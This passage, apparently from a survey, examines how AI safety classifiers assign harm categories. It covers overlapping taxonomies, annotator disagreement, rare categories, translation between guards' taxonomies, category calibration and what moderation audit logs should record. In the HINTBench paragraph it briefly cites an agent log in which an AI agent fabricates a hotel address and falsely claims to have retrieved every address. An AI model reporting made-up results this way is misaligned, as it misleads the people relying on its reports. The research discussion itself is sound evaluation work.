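Many category errors come from the taxonomy itself. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe RabakBench, a safety benchmark for the languages of Singapore, in *Lost in Localization*. They define the more severe level of hate as explicit calls for harm against a protected group. One of their examples, a call to burn a group's temple, is also a threat of violence. Severe hate and physical violence overlapped more than any other pair of categories, while self-harm and the milder level of hate overlapped least with the rest. They judge the categories to be largely separable, so overlap is a problem for particular pairs of categories rather than for a whole taxonomy.

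Messages that break more than one rule are common, at least in test sets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo and relabels every item under 15 categories. In GuardZoo, 35% of the unsafe items broke more than one rule.

Many datasets, such as Iris Content Guard's test set, nevertheless record only one category per item. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) does so even when several harms may apply, partly to keep the annotation consistent and partly because real moderation systems often assign one dominant category. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) required annotators to choose a primary category for each harmful video and allowed them to add a secondary one.

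If a test set has only one label per item, a classifier can be marked wrong for a correct label. Suppose 35% of harmful items break exactly two rules, the annotator records one of the two at random, and the classifier also names one of the two at random. They will disagree on half of these items. About 18% of all harmful items would then count as labelling errors, even though the classifier named a rule that each item did break.

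Single labels cause more trouble in training. DuoGuard's training assigns a 0 to every category that doesn't apply to an item. If the source dataset recorded only the main category, fraud, for a scam that also involves illegal trade, the 0 for illegal trade is wrong, and training lowers a correct score. The verdict is less affected because training still raises the fraud score.

### When annotators agree on harm but not on its kind

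People also agree less on the kind of harm than on whether a prompt is harmful. The clearest evidence is *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 24,051 Arabic prompts in seven harm categories. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.88 for safe or unsafe and 0.81 for the harm category.

Agreement varied widely by category. It was 0.89 for adult content, as high as for the verdict, but 0.77 for harming others and only 0.72 for harassment. Zaghouani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to overlap in meaning between harassment, bullying and harming others. One prompt, about pushing a colleague on the stairs or hitting him, split the annotators between bullying and harming others, but it is harmful under either category.

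Agreement on real messages may well be lower. The annotation teams wrote the prompts to fit the dataset's harm categories, so the prompts are probably clearer examples than ordinary messages are.

A majority of labellers can agree on a verdict without agreeing on a category. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), a study of harmful videos, gives an example in which one labeller marks a video as harmful under "violent behaviour" and a later labeller also marks it as harmful, but under "mental and behavioural health". Neither category then has a majority.

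Suppose three judges agree that a message is harmful, but one calls it fraud, another illegal trade and the third misinformation. Dataset builders handle such splits in very different ways.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to judge whether the chatbot's response in each unsafe conversation in its dataset was harmful. It took a majority vote on safe or unsafe, but kept every category that any model named. Our message would get three categories, each named by one model.

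For RabakBench, Chua and colleagues took a separate majority vote on each category, so disagreement about the category can change the verdict as well. If all three judges considered a message harmful but each named a different category, no category would get two votes, and the message would end up with no harm category, just like a safe message.

Tan and colleagues dropped texts from LionGuard 2's training data if the language models labelling them didn't reach a consensus. This gave better results than majority voting, but it removed the ambiguous messages from which a classifier could learn where one category ends and another begins.

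GuardZoo's method is the most careful of these. Mo and colleagues accepted a label only if three language models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, and human annotators decided the rest. The models failed to agree on 12,327 of the 32,460 items, or 38%. That figure includes disagreements about whether an item was harmful, so it doesn't show how often the models disagreed only about the category.

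Annotators can disagree about the verdict as well as the category. BeaverTails' annotators agreed on the safety label only about 82% of the time. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of just 0.55 for safe or unsafe on prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, and the new annotators reversed the original verdict on 27.5% of them. These prompts were deliberately borderline, so they don't represent ordinary traffic. But they show that the verdict is a reliable standard only for messages that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and that it can be as contestable as the category in borderline cases.

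### Rare categories

A classifier can learn what harmful messages have in common from every harmful example in its training data, but it can learn what sets one category apart only from examples of that category, which can be scarce. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a seven-category classifier that keeps self-harm separate despite having few training examples of it, because public datasets contain little. Ghosh and colleagues found that their dataset needed more examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors. With few examples of a category, a classifier may recognise that a message resembles other harmful messages but be unable to identify the kind of harm.

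More training data wouldn't completely solve this, because choosing the most likely category works against rare ones. For example, a classifier might see 1,000 fraudulent messages and 50 illegal-trade messages, with offers of cheap phones without paperwork making up 10% of the fraud (100 messages) and 50% of the illegal trade (25 messages). The verdict that these offers are harmful is right for all 125. If nothing else distinguishes them, the best guess for each is "fraud", which is right 80% of the time. But the classifier will then mislabel half of the illegal trade, and a count based on its labels will make a rare harm look even rarer.

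One response is to change the mix of training examples. Tan and colleagues removed many examples of the common harms so that LionGuard 2 would train on the six categories in more equal numbers. This should help it detect rare harms, but the training data no longer reflect how common each harm is, so the scores for rare categories may be too high on real traffic.

Another response is to merge categories. Mo and colleagues started with 19 categories and combined those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15. Merging two categories prevents a classifier from confusing them, but it also removes the distinction for people who need it.

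### Translating one taxonomy into another

A label can also become wrong after the classifier has produced it. To compare guards with different taxonomies, researchers translate each guard's categories into a common list, and the categories rarely correspond one to one. Chua and colleagues did this to test 13 guards on RabakBench, which has six categories. Some of their translations were:

| Guard | Its category | RabakBench category |
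|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | hate | insults or hate |
| OpenAI Moderation | illicit/violent | violence and misconduct |
| Llama Guard 3 | sex-related crimes | sexual and misconduct |
| Qwen3Guard | unethical acts | hate, insults and misconduct |
| DuoGuard | privacy | none |

If Qwen3Guard labels a simple insult "unethical acts", the translation turns one reasonable label into three, two of them wrong. The overall verdict is still right, because all three labels count as harmful. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some imprecision is unavoidable and treat the safe/unsafe results as the more reliable comparison, in part because many guards don't report on each category.

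Translating labels into shared categories can create an error even when the original labels agree. Tan and colleagues used the same six categories to test several guards on BeaverTails. They translated the dataset's category "hate speech, offensive language" as "insults", but Llama Guard 4's category "hate" as "hate". If BeaverTails and Llama Guard 4 both label a message as hate speech, the correct answer becomes "insults" and the guard's answer becomes "hate", so the guard's category counts as wrong. Tan and colleagues had a reason to choose "insults", since the BeaverTails category also covers offensive language that targets no protected group, but no single translation suits both kinds of message.

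Category definitions also differ from place to place. Under RabakBench's labelling instructions, abuse about someone's sexuality counts as an insult and not as hate, because sexuality isn't among the eight protected traits that the benchmark takes from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. On a platform whose policy lists sexual orientation as a protected trait, the same message would be hate speech. A platform using either definition would remove the message if it bans both insults and hate.

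A change of category leaves the verdict the same only if both categories are in the policy. BeaverTails has categories for controversial political topics and for unethical behaviour that isn't violent. *CourtGuard* (2026) names such broad categories as one reason items change between safe and unsafe under a different policy. If a message fits only a category that the new policy lacks, it is labelled safe. To avoid this, Chua and colleagues left out categories with no counterpart in RabakBench, such as intellectual property.

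Mo and colleagues relabelled all of GuardZoo because they concluded that direct translation introduced too much mismatch and noise. Few companies that switch guards will relabel years of old records in the same way.

### Blank labels in the training of Iris Content Guard

Iris Content Guard's training shows how a classifier can learn the verdict thoroughly but some category boundaries only in part. Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of language models label 60,361 records as safe or harmful and identify the categories each harmful record violated. They then had to decide how to treat the categories the jury had not identified for a harmful record.

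Treating every category the jury didn't name as a 0 has two drawbacks. First, if the jury labels a scam as fraud, a 0 for illegal activities is probably false, because the two often occur together. Second, a record with one positive category would produce 13 zeros, so a rare category would receive far more zeros than ones. This would push its scores towards zero.

Ovalle and colleagues instead left most of these entries blank. A safe record still gets a 0 in all 14 categories. A harmful record gets a 1 in each category that the jury named and at most one explicit 0, which they call a "far zero", in a category unrelated to any of those. Two categories count as related if records often violate both. Everything else is blank, and the training loss skips it. For a message labelled as fraud, the targets might look like this:

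| Category | Target | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | raises the score |
| Biological weapons | 0 (the far zero) | lowers the score |
| Illegal activities | blank | none |
| The other 11 categories | blank | none |

They also made sure that no category received more far zeros than it had positive examples, which protects the rare ones.

This method avoids teaching the classifier falsehoods, but it also doesn't teach the boundary between related categories. Because fraud is related to illegal activities, a fraudulent message never gets a 0 for illegal activities. Those zeros come only from safe records and from unrelated harms such as biological weapons, so the classifier learns to distinguish illegal activities from these but not from fraud. If it gave every scam a score of 0.9 for illegal activities, the jury's labels would never correct it.

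All of the jury's labels help the verdict separate harmful messages from harmless ones, because every safe record pushes all 14 scores down and every harmful record pushes at least one up.

A second source of training data may supply some of the missing information. For another 106,978 records, Ovalle and colleagues used the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to every category, averaged over three training runs. These targets have no blanks. A scam might get 0.95 for fraud and 0.3 for illegal activities, which teaches the smaller model to tell them apart. But the teacher was trained on 46,839 records from an earlier version of the labelled data. If those records had the same blanks, the teacher had no labelled examples of the boundary between the two categories either, and its probabilities for such cases reflect whatever it learned from general text.

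The results on user requests fit this explanation. Ovalle and colleagues note that the gap between catching a request under any category and catching it under the correct one was widest for sexual content and illegal activities, which overlap with sex crimes and fraud. But this comparison would miss the error that blank labels make most likely. If a scam scores 0.8 for fraud and 0.9 for illegal activities, the comparison counts it as caught under the correct category because the fraud score is high enough. A log that records only the top category will still show "illegal activities".

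### Plain errors and defensible labels

Some labels marked wrong in a test are no worse than the "correct" ones. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons annotators disagree. They may misunderstand or misapply the instructions, the policy may be ambiguous, or they may hold different values. Mistakes call for better training and quality control, ambiguity for clearer wording, and differences in values for deliberation about whose views should count. The study deals with safe/unsafe labels, but the same reasons apply at least as well to categories.

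GLiGuard's "hate & discrimination" label for the message admiring mass murderers is clearly wrong, because the message attacks no protected group. For the Arabic prompt about hitting a colleague, however, "bullying" and "harming others" both fit well. If the test set records only one of them, a classifier that chooses the other is scored as wrong even though its label is reasonable.

One way to tell classifier errors from problems with the category definitions is to give several annotators the written definitions and ask them to mark every category that applies, not just the best one. If no annotator accepts the classifier's label, the label is wrong. If nearly all of them accept it, it is correct, even if most would have put another category first. If they split evenly, the problem is probably in the definitions.

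Clearer definitions can make a previously defensible label plainly wrong, but Oesterling and colleagues observe that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires a decision about values. RabakBench's rule on sexuality is clear, and under that rule "hate" is the wrong label for homophobic abuse. Someone who disagrees with the rule won't be persuaded that the label is wrong.

A cruder solution is to relax the scoring. When Ghosh and colleagues measured category accuracy, they grouped related categories into broader themes and accepted any label from the right theme, because profane or disturbing content may also be hate speech or violence. This method counts many defensible labels as correct, but also plain errors. If hate and violence belonged to the same theme, GLiGuard's mistake would count as correct.

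In the example of 1,000 messages, the classifier labeled 120 frauds as illegal trade and 100 cases of illegal trade as fraud. Suppose a closer reading shows that half of each group break both rules, perhaps because the sellers are passing off counterfeit goods as genuine. Then 73% of the "fraud" labels are right instead of 66%, and 59% of the "illegal trade" labels instead of 37%. Even if all 220 labels were defensible, the figures would rise only to 79% and 81%, because the other mislabeled messages are harmless and fit no category.

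## How accurate and how well calibrated category labels are

A results table with one row per kind of harm can look like evidence about category attribution when it reports only category detection.

Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris Content Guard with seven other models. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items, then counted the harmful items it caught in each category, whatever reason it gave. Qwen3Guard, in its strict mode, caught 43% of the harmful responses in the category for non-sexual child safety. Its taxonomy has no category for child safety, so it can't have named the right one for any of them. The 43% is therefore useful for deciding whether to block such responses with the model, but not for deciding whether to count them with it.

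### Iris Content Guard: any category or the right one

Ovalle and colleagues also counted how often Iris Content Guard's score for the correct category reached the threshold. The last column below is this count divided by the number of items caught under any category, a rough measure of how well the classifier assigns caught items to the correct category.

| Harmful items | Number | Caught under any category | Caught under the right one | Right category, among those caught |
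|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,479 | 78.6% | 75.3% | 96% |
| Sexual content | 96 | 86.5% | 74.0% | 86% |
| Illegal activities | 110 | 76.4% | 66.4% | 87% |
| Coercive control (grooming) | 120 | 88.3% | 82.5% | 93% |
| Biological weapons | 130 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| All responses | 1,040 | 93.2% | 91.5% | 98% |

The four categories in the middle rows are for requests. The gaps for responses were smaller, and the widest, for non-sexual child safety, was between 94.9% and 88.6%.

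These good results are evidence against any general claim that category labels are worthless. The figures for single categories are rough, though. The gap for sexual content comes from 12 requests, and with so few items the true attribution rate could plausibly be between 76% and 92%.

The test is also lenient, because it doesn't penalize extra labels. Iris Content Guard caught 77 of the 88 fraud requests. Suppose its score for illegal activities also reached the threshold for all 77. Every figure in the table would stay the same, but the model would have applied the label "illegal activities" to 77 frauds and to only 73 of the requests that the test set puts in that category, so fewer than half of those labels would match the test set. Some of the extra labels would be defensible, but the test can't show which, because each item has only one true category.

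Someone reading a log needs to know how often a given label is right, which depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the classifier. Suppose a classifier applies the label "illegal activities" to 66% of the messages that belong in that category and wrongly to 10% of fraud messages. With 100 messages of each kind, 66 of 76 labels are right, or 87%. With 1,000 fraud messages and 100 "illegal activities" messages, 66 of 166 are right, or 40%. The test set has 87 to 157 requests in every category, and real traffic is unlikely to be that balanced.

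### Tests that ask for a single category

A stricter test requires the classifier to choose one category and counts any choice other than the expected one as an error. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a guard model that judges images and conversations about images. The largest version chose the expected category out of 15 for 2,990 of 3,900 test items (76.7%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more general model, reached 73.3%.

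Accuracy varied a lot between categories. It was 88% for risky financial practices and 85% for defamation, but 62% for trade and compliance and 53% for false beliefs. The two most common errors were labelling unfair content as toxic (26 items) and labelling fraud or deception as a violation of personal property (25 items). The second error is understandable because the taxonomy lists plagiarised academic papers under personal property and plagiarism in education under fraud.

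On the same benchmark, the model's F1 for the overall verdict was 95.4% on requests and 93.2% on responses. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the contrast suggests that the verdict is the easier task for text. The contrast doesn't hold for images, where F1 was 73.5%. Training may have contributed to the difference between verdicts and categories, because in the final stage Wang and colleagues gave the category loss a fifth of the weight of the risk-level loss.

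The 76.7% includes 1,000 items that lean towards safe, which the benchmark counts as safe when it tests verdicts, so it isn't quite the attribution rate for flagged items. The expected categories came mostly from models. GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o labelled the images, and the team kept only those on which the two models agreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases and gave GPT-5.4 an advantage on the rest. For requests and responses, the team told one model which category to write about and had another check the result. People reviewed 4,500 sampled items and judged 94.3% correct, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the test set.

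The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a test that is cleaner in one respect, because people annotated the categories by hand. The Qwen Team took unsafe prompts and responses from two datasets and added examples from a third to cover every category. They then compared the annotated categories with those chosen by the 4-billion-parameter model that generates its verdict as text. They describe its performance as strong in most categories and attribute the exception, copyright, to the rarity of examples.

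Qwen3Guard's categories make the task easier, however. "Unethical acts" covers hate speech, threats, harassment and defamation, so confusing one of these with another doesn't count as an error. SafeAtlas-VL has separate categories for defamation, toxic content and unfair content. The test also used only unsafe items, so it doesn't cover the labels the model attaches to false alarms.

Naming the exact category is even harder when the evidence is spread over a long record. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logs of AI agents' actions, averaging 24 steps, in which some agents cause harm without being attacked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 80.3% for deciding whether a log was risky. When it also had to find the risky steps and assign each to one of five types, its F1 was 45.9%, and with 12 subtypes it was 36.1%.

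Most of the first drop could come from failing to find the right step, although an answer within three steps counted as correct. The second drop, about ten points when going from five types to 12, is better evidence about naming because the model had to find the steps in both tasks. These are types of agent error rather than harm, but the boundaries between them cause similar trouble. In one log, a lookup for a hotel's address fails, and the agent claims to have retrieved every address and makes one up. The correct type is "factual" because the agent invented an address. If it had falsely claimed that the lookup itself succeeded, the type would be "state".

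### Missed harms and wrong labels

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label training data for much smaller classifiers, then tested Llama Guard 3 and the smaller classifiers on the same benchmarks. When a model failed to name the right category for a harmful prompt, it most often called the prompt safe rather than naming a wrong category. Hate and defamation had the most of these failures, followed by illicit acts. Llama Guard 3 called 1,520 of 5,761 harmful prompts (26%) safe.

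Iris Content Guard's results on requests fit this finding. It missed 317 harmful requests completely and flagged only 48 others without naming a correct category. A test that measures only how well a model categorizes harmful items, such as the one for Qwen3Guard, doesn't show how many of those items the model would have missed.

"Safe" was Llama Guard 3's most common wrong answer, but the six wrong categories together could account for more errors than "safe" did. The F1 scores suggest that the model gave many of the harmful prompts it flagged the wrong category. If it had caught 74% of harmful prompts and labelled all of those correctly, its F1 would be about 0.85. Its actual F1, averaged over the seven categories, was between 0.54 and 0.59 on each of the three sets of harmful prompts.

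Rare categories could account for part of the shortfall, because they count as much as common ones in this average. The test labels could account for another part, because da Cruz Filho and colleagues mapped each benchmark's categories to their own seven without checking the mapping against human judgement. But wrong category predictions for flagged prompts probably explain much of the shortfall.

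A category's F1 score doesn't distinguish detection errors, where the classifier fails to flag a harmful prompt, from attribution errors, where it flags the prompt but names the wrong category. Suppose 100 prompts are about self-harm. One classifier flags 60 of them and labels all 60 correctly. Another flags all 100 but labels only 60 as self-harm. Both classifiers have 60% recall for self-harm, although the first makes only detection errors and the second only attribution errors. On the set based on a public safety standard, Llama Guard 3's F1 was 0.78 for physical harm but 0.38 for illicit acts. These scores don't show how much of the weaker result comes from each kind of error.

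The smaller classifiers were also weak on illicit acts and harmful advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the shared weakness to the category definitions rather than to model size. That may be right, but the smaller classifiers were trained on Llama Guard 3's labels, so they would probably inherit its weaknesses whatever the cause.

### Category probabilities from generated text

*Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three ways to compute category scores for a guard that writes its answer as text. All three use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and none requires a separate run with only one category in the input, as the method used by Inan and colleagues does.

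Suppose a guard's possible answers to one message have these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| safe | 0.10 |
| unsafe: fraud | 0.36 |
| unsafe: fraud, illegal trade | 0.18 |
| unsafe: illegal trade | 0.18 |
| unsafe: illegal trade, fraud | 0.18 |

The guard normally chooses the likeliest token at each step, so it writes "unsafe", then "fraud", and stops.

The conditional probability of a code is the probability that the guard writes it next, given everything already written. After "unsafe", the guard writes "fraud" as the first code with probability (0.36 + 0.18) / 0.90 = 0.60. This figure is based on the assumption that the message is unsafe.

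The joint probability also includes the probabilities of the earlier steps. The guard writes "unsafe" with probability 0.90 and then "fraud" with probability 0.60, so the joint probability is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

The marginal probability adds up every answer that contains the code, wherever it appears:

P(c | x) = Σ P(T | x), summed over all answers T that contain category c,

where x is the message. For fraud this is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72. For illegal trade it is 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.54. The guard's written answer leaves out illegal trade, although the guard is more likely than not to include it. This happens because the probability is split between answers that list the two codes in different orders.

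A real guard has too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities. Praharaj and Kasundra therefore follow only the most likely tokens at each step, which together hold 99% of the probability, and stop after a fixed number of tokens or when an answer becomes extremely unlikely. Following several answers takes longer than generating one, which matters more for live filtering than for reviewing stored conversations.

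They tested the method on two versions of Llama Guard and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model with no special training as a guard:

| Model | Test data | F1, written answer | F1, marginal | AUROC, conditional | AUROC, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Synthetic | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.430 | 0.442 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Synthetic | 0.701 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
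| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.418 | 0.449 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Synthetic | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.876 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BeaverTails | 0.373 | 0.424 | 0.677 | 0.809 |

The joint and conditional methods had almost the same AUROC. The marginal method did better in every row, especially on ranking. A likely reason is that the other two score only the codes in the written answer, so they can't rank the categories that the guard left out.

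The size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary messages. Praharaj and Kasundra designed each of the 2,300 or so synthetic items to break at least two or three rules, which is when a written answer is most likely to leave one out. Language models wrote the items and checked their labels. On BeaverTails, F1 stayed below 0.45 for all three models, though some of the errors may come from the mismatch between BeaverTails' categories and Llama Guard's.

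F1 and AUROC don't measure whether the new scores are calibrated. The 0.72 in the example is the probability that the guard will write "fraud". It equals the probability that the message is fraud only if the guard writes "fraud" about as often as messages of this kind are fraud. Checking this requires a comparison with labelled messages.

### What category calibration means

Category calibration applies the definition used for the overall score to each category separately. For every category c and every score u,

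P(y꜀ = 1 | p꜀ = u) = u,

where p꜀ is the score for category c and y꜀ is 1 if the message belongs to it.

Under a weaker standard, a guard is well calibrated if its highest-scoring category is correct as often as the score implies. A guard can meet this standard overall while its scores for particular categories are badly off.

Researchers who measure calibration for multilabel classifiers have often pooled the scores for all labels before comparing them with the true frequencies. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, point out that errors on different labels can then cancel out. Suppose a safety classifier gives 100 messages a fraud score of 0.8 and 65 are fraud, and gives 100 others a self-harm score of 0.8 and 95 are about self-harm. Of the 200 pooled scores, 160 (80%) belong to true cases, so the measured error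 is zero, even though the classifier is overconfident about fraud and underconfident about self-harm by 15 percentage points each.

Measuring calibration separately for each category solves that problem, but the many low scores can still hide errors in the few high ones, as they can for the overall score. Suppose 1,000 messages have a self-harm score of 0.01 and ten of them are about self-harm, which matches the score. Another eight messages score 0.9, but only four are about self-harm, so their scores are too high by 0.40. The classifier would label only these eight as self-harm, yet the ordinary expected calibration error across all 1,008 messages is 8/1,008 × 0.40, or about 0.003.

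Henning and colleagues therefore separate the messages that score at least 0.5 for a label from those that score less. They sort each side into groups of roughly equal size, usually five per side, with at least five messages in a group. If one side has fewer than ten messages, each side becomes a single group. Their measure, ECE_ML, is then

ECE_ML = (1/C) Σ꜀ (1/M꜀) Σₘ |y꜀ₘ − p꜀ₘ|,

where C is the number of labels and M꜀ is the number of groups for label c. In group m, y꜀ₘ is the share of messages that have the label and p꜀ₘ is the average score. Every group counts equally, whatever its size. In the self-harm example there are two groups with gaps of 0 and 0.40, so the error is 0.20 instead of 0.003.

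The choice of groups affects how reliably calibration can be measured. With the usual ten intervals of equal width, 73% of the non-empty groups in one news dataset contained ten messages or fewer, too few for a reliable frequency. The new method reduced this to 22%. Making all groups the same size doesn't work either, because every message that gets a rare label then ends up in one group with many that don't, so rare labels look well calibrated regardless of the scores.

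### Results on news topics and medical codes

Henning and colleagues used their measure on news topics and medical codes, not on safety categories. The problems are similar, though, because in both, one text can have several labels and many labels are rare.

The news test set had about 780,000 articles and 103 possible topics. BERT, a small language model often used for classification, had an average error of 7.8 percentage points after standard training. The error was 5.0 points for common topics and 8.3 for rare ones. Training with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with confidence, reduced the average to 5.4 points and slightly improved accuracy.

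Common methods for helping with rare labels made calibration worse. Giving positive examples extra weight based on their label's rarity raised the average error to 14.8 points, and to 20.4 points for rare topics.

The medical results show that even a careful average can mislead. The task was to label hospital notes with diagnosis and procedure codes chosen from thousands of possibilities. On the development data, BERT's average error was only 3.2 points, but its error on the 144 most common codes was 18.9 points. Nearly 8,000 codes were rare, and the model seldom or never predicted many of them, so their errors were close to zero and pulled the average down. A model designed for medical coding had an error of about 10 points on the common codes. Anyone testing a guard should look at the error for each category before averaging.

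Henning and colleagues also tested scores drawn from generated text. They asked two large language models to list the topics of news articles, then took the probability of each topic's first token as its score. This is close to the conditional method that Praharaj and Kasundra tested. The average error on the development data was 22.5 points for Llama 3.3 and 27.9 for Qwen 2.5. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked no better. When the prompt included similar articles with their correct topics, the error fell to between 7 and 9 points with either method, about the same as BERT's 8.9 points on the same data.

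These models had no training on the task, so a dedicated guard model might do much better. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a token's probability is a calibrated category score.

All such measurements depend on each message having one correct label. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on whether a certain kind of message is fraud, and the test set uses the majority's label. A classifier that gives these messages a fraud score of 0.6 matches that split exactly, but its measured error is 0.40 because these messages are all labeled fraud. Henning and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The problem matters more for safety categories that overlap, such as bullying and harming others, than for categories on which annotators nearly always agree.

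### Category scores in guard models

The guard tests described above count correct labels or rank scores. None of them compares a category's scores with how often that category is really present, so they can't show that the scores are calibrated probabilities.

ProbGuard claims calibration only for its risk score. Praharaj and Kasundra go further and conclude that the marginal method gives "the most robust and accurate confidence scores". Their results support this if "accurate" means better at ranking categories, but don't show that a label with a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time.

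A reader could mistake the category scores from the classifiers built by da Cruz Filho and colleagues for probabilities. For an unsafe prompt, the classifiers output a line with the code of each category that reached 0.5, followed by its score. Self-harm had only about 1,300 training examples, so the team gave positive examples extra weight when training the neural classifiers. The weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, or roughly 8 for self-harm. With this weighting, a self-harm score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance, though a reviewer would naturally read it that way.

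This weight changes what the score means. If p is the true probability and w is the weight, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly gives the score

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 8, the score reaches 0.5 when the true probability is 1/9, or about 11%. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, so actual scores could be higher or lower.

The weighting still helped detection. When the team removed it from one of their classifiers, F1 for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20, and the share of harmful prompts the classifier caught fell from 49% to 26%. A developer who cares mainly about catching rare harms may reasonably accept inflated scores, as long as nobody reads them as probabilities.

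Ovalle and colleagues are more cautious about Iris ContentGuard, and tell teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations. That advice doesn't require calibrated scores. A threshold of 0.3 for self-harm can work well even if a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance that the category applies.

Checking category calibration takes many more labelled messages than checking the verdict, because each category needs its own sample. If 100 messages score about 0.8 for fraud and 80 of them are fraud, the true share among all messages with that score could still be between about 71% and 87%. A company would need about 4,200 labels to check three score ranges this precisely for each of 14 categories. Most messages score near zero in every category, so the company would have to select messages by their scores instead of labelling a random sample.

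## What audit records need when category labels are unreliable

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct and test a decision. For a safety classifier, that means working out how the scores produced a flag and checking whether the flagged message broke the rule named in the record.

If nobody has altered its entries, a log can prove that a score crossed a threshold, but not that the content broke a rule. Even if fraud scores were perfectly calibrated, about one in 20 messages with a score of 0.95 wouldn't be fraud, and the log wouldn't show which ones. Someone has to read the message and compare it with the rule.

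### Logging only the verdict and the top label

A company might log only the verdict and the highest-scoring category. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An auditor needs to know what the classifier decided and why.
2. The verdict records what it decided.
3. The top label records why.
4. Logging more would cost storage and expose users' data for no benefit.

A log that stores only the verdict and the top category label is enough for counting flagged messages, but it is a poor record of why they were flagged. Suppose a classifier flags any message with a category score of 0.5 or more, and a message scores 0.62 for fraud and 0.60 for illegal trade. The log entry is "unsafe, fraud", although the illegal trade score would have triggered the flag on its own. The entry would be the same if fraud had scored 0.99 and illegal trade 0.01.

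If an auditor reads the message and decides that it isn't fraud, the short log makes the flag look like a false alarm. With both scores, the auditor knows to check the rule on illegal trade first.

The lead of 0.02 doesn't show that fraud is the likelier category, because category scores may not be calibrated. A minor update to the model could change the scores to 0.60 for fraud and 0.61 for illegal trade, and the label would become "illegal trade". Anyone comparing short logs from before and after the update might think users had started writing about something else.

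Storage cost is also a weak reason not to keep every category score. Fourteen four-byte scores take up 56 bytes, so the scores for a billion messages would fit in 56 gigabytes. Privacy is a better reason for caution, since a high self-harm score is sensitive information about a person, but the scores reveal much less than the message does.

If an auditor asks for scores that a company didn't save, the company can run the classifier again, but only if it has kept the message, the exact model and the settings.

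### What a usable record contains

A fuller record of the same message might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The message, or a reference number that leads to it | Message 48213 | Read it against the policy |
| Every score | Fraud 0.62, illegal trade 0.60, the other 12 below 0.10 | See which categories could have triggered the flag |
| Thresholds | 0.5 for every category | Check which scores crossed them |
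| Combining rule | Flag if any category reaches its threshold, and use the highest as the label | Recalculate the verdict and the label |
| Model version and settings | Version 2.1, with earlier messages as context | Run the classifier again |
| Taxonomy version | Policy of March 2026 | Apply the definitions in force at the time |
| Final action | Blocked automatically | Compare the verdict with what the company did |
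| Human label | Illegal trade, from a reviewer who had not seen the machine's label | Test the category |

The scores should include any separate output for the verdict, such as GLiGuard's safe/unsafe output. The combining rule should include any later step that can change the verdict, such as GLiGuard's reset after a refusal. If a guard writes its answer as text, the company should save both the answer and the probability of "unsafe", since the two can conflict.

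Audit records need the taxonomy version because a company can change a category without changing the model. If it moves counterfeit goods from "fraud" to "illegal trade" in April, a "fraud" label on a counterfeit listing from March may have been correct at the time but look wrong to an auditor using the new definitions.

The audit record should show whether a person took part in the final action. HateAid (2025), a group that campaigns against online abuse, argues that very uniform processing times on TikTok and X suggest large-scale automated moderation, which the platforms fail to label as the law requires. Processing times are only indirect evidence, and a record of human involvement would settle the question. HateAid also found that missing reference numbers make it hard for users to follow up on decisions and preserve evidence.

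An audit record should show whether each label came from a person or a second model, because an auditor who sees only "reviewed" can't tell whether anyone has read the message. This distinction is needed even when models and people agree well, as they did in a comparison by Ovalle and colleagues, whose jury of language models matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

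### Reviewers who have already seen the machine's label

A human label is weaker evidence if the reviewer saw the machine's label first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how suggested labels affected 410 crowdworkers, who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions, while the others saw tags from a language model. For some, the tags were listed below the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from AI. For others, the tags were already highlighted in the form.

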